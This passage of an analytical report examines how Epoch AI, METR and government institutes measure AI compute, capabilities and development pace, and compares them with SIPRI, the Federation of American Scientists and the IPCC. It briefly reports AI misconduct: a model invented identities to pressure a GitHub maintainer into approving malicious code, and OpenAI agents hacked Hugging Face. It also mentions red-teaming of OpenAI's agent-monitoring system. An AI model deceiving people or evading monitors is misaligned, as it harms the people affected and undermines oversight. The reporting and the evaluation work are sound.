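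Each entry has a label showing how far off it might be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that since June 2024 the labels have stood for 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Label | Range | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous |
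| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Mostly plausible guesses about hardware and training time |

Such ranges are an improvement on the Federation's warhead counts, but they are too wide for some of regulators' intended uses. Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If the estimate is "confident", the true figure could be from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. If it is "speculative", the range runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. A regulator could not tell from either range whether the model was over the threshold.

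The estimates are better suited to measuring trends than individual models, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of entries, provided that Epoch AI doesn't err in the same direction for all the secretive companies. About nine in ten of the true values should fall within the stated ranges. Testing this would require many later disclosures, but a company that hides the details of a training run has little reason to publish them afterwards.

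### The data-centre tracker

Companies can hide a training run more easily than the data centre where it takes place. In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a database of 13 large American data centres, which has since grown to 96 sites, including some abroad. Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at 15.1 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, more than New York City's peak demand.

Epoch AI's researchers learn of new sites from news reports, company announcements and permits, and sometimes search satellite images of a whole county. An AI data centre looks like a warehouse with large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Most of the generators burn diesel, so the owner usually needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

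The estimate depends most on the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the units and their fans, measure them, and calculate how much heat they can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computers and then the number of chips. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

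A site with 100 megawatts for computing has room for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each of which needs about 2,090 watts including its share of the other equipment. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, the site's capacity is about 121,000 H100-equivalents. With Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it would be only about 75,000. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

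Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with missile silos. Epoch AI has some advantages over them, since local governments publish permits and companies often publicise their buildings. But it often can't tell which AI company is renting a site. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that the tracker covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent.

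Epoch AI publishes its formulas and many of its sources, so other analysts can check much of this work. However, the Federation of American Scientists points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Two people could therefore use the same formula and still disagree about what they were counting.

### Hits and misses

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This was within 1 per cent of the roughly 212 megawatts calculated from the cooling water flow listed in a permit. Epoch AI's estimate was also nearly exact in the one other case where it had a known cooling capacity.

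For other sites, Epoch AI could only compare the results with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips. The estimates came to between 77 and 118 per cent of those reference values. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if Epoch AI had not adjusted its cooling formula using the same data. The largest error was bigger before that adjustment. Climate modellers face the same objection when they test a model against weather they used to tune it.

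Epoch AI also describes making a large error when it applied its formula for cooling towers to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. The formula gave 1.5 gigawatts, but the equipment turned out to be a different type, air-cooled condensers. The staff noticed the mistake because the figure was absurd for a building of that size. The same mistake could go unnoticed at a site where it happened to give a reasonable number.

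The tracker has also made forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total power during 2026. Epoch AI's latest figures for the largest sites give the power for computing, and total power is usually 20 to 50 per cent higher:

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Latest computing power (MW) | Implied total power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
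| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 | 1.24–1.56 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | 946 | 1.14–1.42 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | 636 | 0.76–0.95 |
| Meta Prometheus | May | below 473 | below 0.71 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 | 0.99–1.24 |

Two of the sites have clearly passed a gigawatt and Abilene almost certainly has, while Microsoft's apparently has not. Prometheus is missing from the list of the five largest, so it also seems to have fallen short, unless Epoch AI now counts its parts separately. Epoch AI correctly predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data centre of 2026, but it expected 1.4 million H100-equivalents and now estimates 1.11 million. The forecasts were too optimistic overall, perhaps because they relied partly on the builders' schedules. But Epoch AI produced both the forecasts and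 the current estimates, so comparing them can't show whether its measurements are right.

### What company disclosures add

In September 2026 Epoch AI began estimating how much computing capacity each leading developer uses, including capacity it rents. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity, measured in electrical power, reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, 6 per cent less. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

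Anthropic had disclosed much less. Epoch AI's main evidence was a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look small, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 842,000 to 1,717,000.

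Anthropic's filing for a public sale of its shares became available the next month and provided a possible check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported this expense for the first half of the year, or about $18 billion annually. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, 1.19 million of them would cost about $20 billion a year, and Anthropic was presumably still adding more.

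So either Anthropic was paying less per chip by 2026 or the estimate is somewhat too high. Lower prices are plausible because rents for H100s had been falling and Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. But Epoch AI had already noticed a similar discrepancy. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 at $6.8 billion, about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about 75 per cent of OpenAI's. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range would cost about $14 billion a year at the 2024 price, so the filing is consistent with much of the range. Filings are written for investors, who care about dollars, so they can leave the number of chips uncertain.

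The filing gives a cleaner test of revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an August article in Epoch AI's newsletter, repeated reports that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $16.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic then reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The earlier figure was about right, but Epoch AI was repeating other people's reporting, so most of the credit belongs to whoever obtained the figure.

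None of these checks is as good as the American disclosure of 5,113 warheads in 2010, which tested a published estimate of the same quantity. The Omaha permit comes closest, but it covers only one building. Training compute, the figure that laws use, has been tested the least.

### Rules and income

Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations and does no lobbying, though its staff may state their own opinions. Before accepting paid work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and any agreement with industry about access to data. It prefers work it can release publicly but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

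Epoch AI gets the great majority of its money from one donor, Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, or about 96 per cent of the total for listed donations with a stated amount.

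Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's reports. In Epoch AI's (2026) review of 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's AI policy grants, calls them a frequent source for the funder's work on how soon advanced AI will arrive. A funder that relies on the figures for its decisions has good reason to want them accurate. Still, Epoch AI would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving if the funder's priorities changed, as MacArthur's did when it stopped funding nuclear work.

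Epoch AI also sells services to companies whose progress it measures. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government agencies and investment firms. In 2025 Google DeepMind commissioned a report on whether AI could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, and Epoch AI concluded that the likely obstacles could be overcome. That conclusion favors AI companies, though it could still be correct. Epoch AI names the sponsor, so readers can take it into account.

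The list of clients gives no amounts, so readers cannot calculate what share of Epoch AI's income comes from AI companies. The share was probably small in 2025. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and clients that year, and the listed donations come to almost $10 million. If Epoch AI counts both figures the same way, all its clients together paid only a few hundred thousand dollars.

SIPRI also accepts money from parties it measures, but it publishes the amounts. Epoch AI depends much more on a single source of funding than SIPRI does on Sweden or Our World in Data does on the Gates Foundation.

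Unusually, Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI becomes more important, the shares will rise and it will have more money when its work matters most. But this gives it a financial interest in the industry's growth. If its researchers found that spending on AI was about to collapse, publishing the finding could reduce the value of its investments. Holding an ordinary index fund would make its stated neutrality on AI progress easier to believe.

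### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest concerned FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI commissioned and no other AI company could access. Epoch AI told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's role only if they explicitly asked. Some of them therefore helped build a test for OpenAI's models without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it.

In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called the failure to inform contributors a mistake. He promised that Epoch AI would tell all contributors who was paying, name the funders when it released a benchmark, keep ownership of its benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. These rules address the main complaints, but Epoch AI adopted them only after the failure had done damage.

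Epoch AI kept working with OpenAI, which also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, and set 20 of these aside as a private "holdout". If a company's model does much better on problems the company has seen than on the holdout, that is grounds for suspicion. But with only 20 problems in the holdout, each is worth five percentage points, so a modest advantage would be hard to distinguish from luck.

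A newer benchmark avoids much of this difficulty by using mathematical problems that nobody has solved, with software to check solutions. OpenAI paid for work on the checking software in 2026. Access to the questions gives a company less of an advantage because there are no answers to leak. But this approach works only where a computer can recognize a correct solution, and many of the abilities that governments worry about are much harder to score.

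## METR and the government institutes: testing models with the developers' consent

Epoch AI can study a data centre without asking its owner, but outsiders can't test a model before release, or learn how much a company's own researchers rely on it, unless the company agrees or the law requires it to cooperate. METR and the government testing institutes have mostly worked by agreement. METR needs the least help from developers for its best-known figures, because they cover released models that it can use much as any customer would.

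### Measuring ability in hours

METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent is a model given tools and left to work through a task in many steps. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. METR then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, checks suspicious runs for cheating,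 and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. METR also publishes the horizon for 80 per cent success, which in this example would be 30 minutes.

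A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, but warns against taking the number literally. METR has few very long tasks, and often had to guess how long people would need for them. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there is little data near the task length at which it would fail half the time, so small choices in fitting the curve can change the estimate a lot. METR (2026)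 reported in March that correcting a mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the horizon has no dependable upper error bound for models near that limit. The older figures have been more stable. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and the new figures generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

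The horizon is easy to misread, like SIPRI's unit for arms transfers. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Its contractors also start without knowing the project, so a 12-hour task is closer to 12 hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. Horizons for other kinds of work may be far longer or shorter.

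METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so an outsider can refit the curve. Checking those results is harder because some of the tasks are private.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

The time horizon of a released model reveals little about how fast a company is developing the next one. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied the pace of development at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The study was therefore an audit of Anthropic's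 records more than a test of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

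METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The public numbers alone are enough to conclude "faster than before", but "twice as fast" is much less certain.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI's contribution it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR of early signs that AI might soon make important contributions by itself, though it could not yet do so in the most important parts of training.

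In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) tried to reconcile the polls with a 2.5-fold speedup in improving algorithms. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, research output rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast would then take about six times the labour (2.5² = 6.25). Discoveries also get harder to make, so she estimated that it would take roughly ten times the labour. This is close to the polls, but it depends heavily on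 how much weight the formula gives to labour.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

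This is a serious reason, and not only a commercial one. If an estimate of algorithmic progress shows rivals which methods work, publishing it could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to help people understand. But a company could use the same reason to withhold almost anything informative about its research. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

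Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of evidence it could not show readers. Its readers can therefore see more clearly where the gaps are than SIPRI's or the Federation's readers can when a government withholds a document.

The strongest case for this kind of access comes from what METR reported about Anthropic's earlier statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly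 two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached if progress doubles from its earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might soon reach the policy's threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

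METR (2026) had been harsher about Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had even counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to contradict a company that gives it access.

### What readers can check

METR's graph includes scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. If Anthropic later releases some of these models, outsiders can rerun the benchmarks and compare the results, but they would still have to take Anthropic's word for when each model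 first became available to its staff.

The 80 per cent estimate is much harder to check, because most of METR's reasons for it are redacted. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had described a better standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions, so evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. This would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to choose friendly ones. She thought METR had come close to this standard in August, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of the standard, through no fault of METR's.

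Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which also counts in the result's favour. Berkeley Earth's result likewise went against what Richard Muller had believed, but his critics could download his data.

News reports overstated the finding. AP (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

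### Payment and independence

METR accepts donations, but it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, meaning free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens are worth money to an organization that uses models heavily, and METR could make the arrangement easier to judge by publishing their value each year, as SIPRI does with its donors' gifts.

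Access probably matters more than money. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

A broader arrangement began during the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms reported by Sizov (2026) for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed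 in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are clearly better than a right to redact anything non-public, although "model architectures" could still cover much of what METR would want to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

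Gyges is right about authority, and Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is overstated. The criticism is weaker against METR as a provider of information. METR had read both versions of the August report, so it could disclose that the private one was worded less certainly, and it did not need the power to punish anyone to do so. But its findings depend on Anthropic continuing to give it access.

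### The government institutes

Governments have more authority than METR but have mostly relied on consent too. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 without any legal power to demand access to models. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their results.

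The American centre needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it could run on its own computers. The institutes can therefore be most outspoken about open models, many of which are Chinese, but must negotiate early access to the leading American ones. Readers comparing the published evaluations should allow for this difference.

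Tests by the institutes can turn up behaviour that a benchmark score would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub to approve malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the framework in August, with tests of hacking ability. The White House did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still secret in September, and *The Information* reported in November that the administration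 was refusing to release information about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that the large companies had read the framework, but the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

The framework is less voluntary than its name suggests, because government intervention has given companies a strong reason to cooperate. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

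The American government has therefore gained earlier access and more influence over companies that might refuse it, but the public has gained very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The organization counts warheads for the same reason. Conner adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose its early access to American models, and the world would lose one of the few independent assessments of what they can do.

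### Consent and treaty inspection

None of the earlier providers needed permission for each measurement. Governments can leave SIPRI and the Federation with less evidence by publishing less, but they can't stop either organization from making an estimate. Arms control inspection is a closer parallel to testing models with developers' consent, since states agree to let inspectors in. Under New START, for example, Russia and the United States inspected each other's bases.

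The important difference is when consent is given. A state that signs an inspection agreement consents once, usually for years, and later refusals have consequences. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples in North Korea that did not match its declaration of how much plutonium it had produced. They asked to visit two more sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not complete its measurement, but it found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

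METR had no equivalent rule to invoke when Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, so it could only tell readers what had happened. Readers can't know whether Anthropic had something to hide or a good reason for stopping, because the company had never promised to complete the check. Inspection treaties also usually bind several parties at once, which makes secrecy easier to give up. A company that opens its records alone may help its competitors, but a shared obligation would expose them all equally.

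A company that expects an embarrassing result can withhold consent, so the published assessments may describe the more cooperative part of the industry. METR has worked with several other developers. It and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

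Working with developers' consent can be defended because evaluators would often learn nothing without it. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not a model that already helps Anthropic's researchers or a private estimate that differs from the public one. A partly redacted assessment from inside is better than an outsider's guess about the same question, provided readers treat it as a well-informed account and not as a measurement they could repeat.

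### Making access compulsory

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission's AI Office the legal power to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand access to them, and appoint independent experts for the work. METR gives the office technical help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

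Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Mowshowitz supports a quicker measure, having Congress subpoena Anthropic, which the journalist Kelsey Piper first suggested. Legislators could then read the whole assessment, but a subpoena would produce one set of documents, not a regular series of figures.

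A right of entry would not by itself give the public better data. Bank examiners can see almost everything in a bank, but their reports are confidential, so an AI law modelled on banking could inform officials without informing the public. Legislators would have to decide separately what evaluators may publish. They could let companies withhold sensitive evidence at first and require its release after two or three years, when it would be less useful to competitors. The American government made this kind of delayed disclosure in 2010, when it released its past warhead totals and let everyone see how accurate the Federation's old estimates had been.

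## What made the earlier providers trusted

People readily accept figures that help their cause, so the best evidence that a provider is trusted is that people with reason to object use its figures. The earlier providers have done well by this standard. TASS printed SIPRI's figure for Russia without disputing it, Saudi Arabia agreed to the IPCC's sentence on human influence, and Richard Muller confirmed the temperature records he had doubted. But the providers work under very different arrangements. Nobody recorded when people began to trust them, so the table's last row uses early signs of official use or the first chance to check the figures.

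| | SIPRI | Federation of American Scientists | Climate modelling groups | IPCC | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly governments; Sweden about 45 per cent in 2024 | Foundations and individual donors | Mostly governments, each funding its own centre | Governments, voluntarily | Foundations, other donors and readers |
| Who appoints the leaders | Swedish government appoints the board, which picks the director | Its own board | Each centre's parent body | Governments elect the bureau | The charity's trustees |
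| Open methods and data | Yes, with some guesswork for China | Partly; some evidence is private | Yes, for inputs and results | Yes, including reviewers' comments | Yes, where licences allow |
| Could rivals repeat the work? | Mostly, from public budgets | In principle, but few try | Yes; more than 30 centres run the same experiments | The reading, but not the governments' approval | The charts, but not easily the pandemic data |
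| Outside checks | Few; none for China | American disclosures since 2010 | Later warming | Review by science academies in 2010 | Few |
| Errors | Revises old figures | Revises estimates and explains why | Public reports of faults; repeat runs | Formal correction procedure | Corrects or replaces series online |
| Policy positions | Yes | Yes | None as a project | No recommendations | Occasionally |
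| Time | No clear date; first Yearbook in 1969 | 23 years to the first full official check | Decades before warming could test early projections | 4 years to the UN climate convention of 1992 | About 6 years to wide official use in the pandemic |

### Funding and appointments

SIPRI is the best argument for state funding. According to its accounts, its core grant from parliament was the same in 2024 and 2025, while its project income changed by SEK 7 million. A steady grant lets an institute update a data series in years when no donor wants to pay for it. But the Federation of American Scientists built its reputation with funding from a few foundations, so a provider can become trusted without state funding or a large number of funders.

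Government involvement can also look worse than it turns out to be. SIPRI's *Governing Board* lists Stefan Löfven as chair since June 2022. He had been Sweden's prime minister until November 2021, and his party was still in power when he took the post. The political connection could hardly be clearer, but there is no sign that it has affected any of SIPRI's figures.

Trust does not guarantee enough funding either. Governments continue to use the IPCC's findings, but its trust fund received only 3.8 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent 6.9 million (IPCC, 2026). Inside Climate News reported in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, still expected to have enough money for the current round of reports, which runs to 2029.

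None of the five sells its figures to the parties it measures. SIPRI comes closest to a conflict of interest, because Sweden is one of the countries in its database. But Sweden's budget is public, and its military spending is a tiny part of the world total.

### Policy positions

The IPCC has the strongest reason to avoid recommending policies, because governments that disagree about what to do must approve its summaries, and each would find something to reject in a list of recommendations. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* quotes praise for the panel as "singularly successful" at winning the trust of "all governments".

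Providers can't have needed to be indifferent to the outcome to be trusted, because SIPRI's founders wanted to help disarmament and the Federation campaigns for smaller arsenals. The Federation's campaigning even led to better evidence about its accuracy. Kristensen wrote in 2010 that the Federation had long urged the US government to make the disclosure that tested the Federation's estimate of the American stockpile.

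Experiments also suggest that scientists lose less credibility by taking a position than many of them fear. In one, researchers at George Mason University showed American adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist (PsyPost, 2017). Of the six kinds of statement in the posts, only a call for more nuclear power harmed the credibility of the scientist or the scientist's colleagues.

A Dutch experiment tested a milder subject, whether people should replace garden paving with plants. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 996 people to read a text in which an invented professor either stayed neutral or told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!" Each text came with either a chart or a photograph. Readers rated the professor on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence, on a seven-point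 scale.

All four versions scored between 5.1 and 5.3 on average, and no two differed significantly. When the researchers compared only the two texts, regardless of picture, the advocate scored slightly higher (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments). The advocate did best on questions about caring and sensitivity, which are not the most important qualities in a provider of warhead counts.

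In the experiment, advocacy also slightly widened the gap between readers who worried about climate change and those who did not (p = 0.029). A data provider most needs to convince readers who dislike its message, so this effect may matter more than the higher average. Both experiments asked ordinary people about one scientist they had never heard of, so the results are weaker evidence about how a Russian diplomat judges an institute that has published figures for decades.

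Whether a data provider must stay silent on policy therefore seems to depend on its job. The IPCC has to, because the governments that read its reports must also approve the text. SIPRI can publish its spending data even if no government agrees with its views on arms control.

### Openness, checks and rivals

Climate science provides the best evidence that openness builds trust. Berkeley Earth could rebuild the temperature record from the raw readings, while the Climatic Research Unit's handling of data requests damaged its reputation.

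Openness does not seem to fully explain why these providers were trusted. The Federation's researchers use private conversations with officials, which nobody else can check, but the Congressional Research Service still quotes the Federation's numbers. SIPRI remained a standard source even though it lost the working files behind more than a decade of its spending figures.

Research on official statistics also points to independence. NatCen's *Public confidence in official statistics* reports a 2023 online and postal survey on Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), a government body. About 99 per cent of people who had used official statistics trusted the ONS, as did 82 per cent of those who had not. The non-users probably weren't persuaded by reading its published methods. Users may trust the ONS more because they have seen its data, or they may use the data because they already trusted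 it.

In the UK Statistics Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics*, 63 per cent of people who trusted figures from the Office for National Statistics said they did so because it had no vested interest in the results or did not manipulate them, and 56 per cent mentioned its expertise. Among people who distrusted the figures, the most common reason was that politicians misrepresented the data, which 49 per cent gave. So a provider can lose trust because of how other people use its figures, as climate modellers found when researchers treated RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the expected future.

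Outside checks helped the Federation most, in 2010 and again in 2013. In 2013 an American official said that the stockpile had fallen 87 per cent from its peak. The Pentagon's fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) had put the peak at 31,255 warheads, so the official's figure implied that about 4,063 were left. Kristensen and Norris had estimated 4,650. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* recounts that Kristensen asked about the discrepancy, and the official replied that he had made an error and the reduction was "approximately" 85 per cent, which implied about 4,688 warheads.

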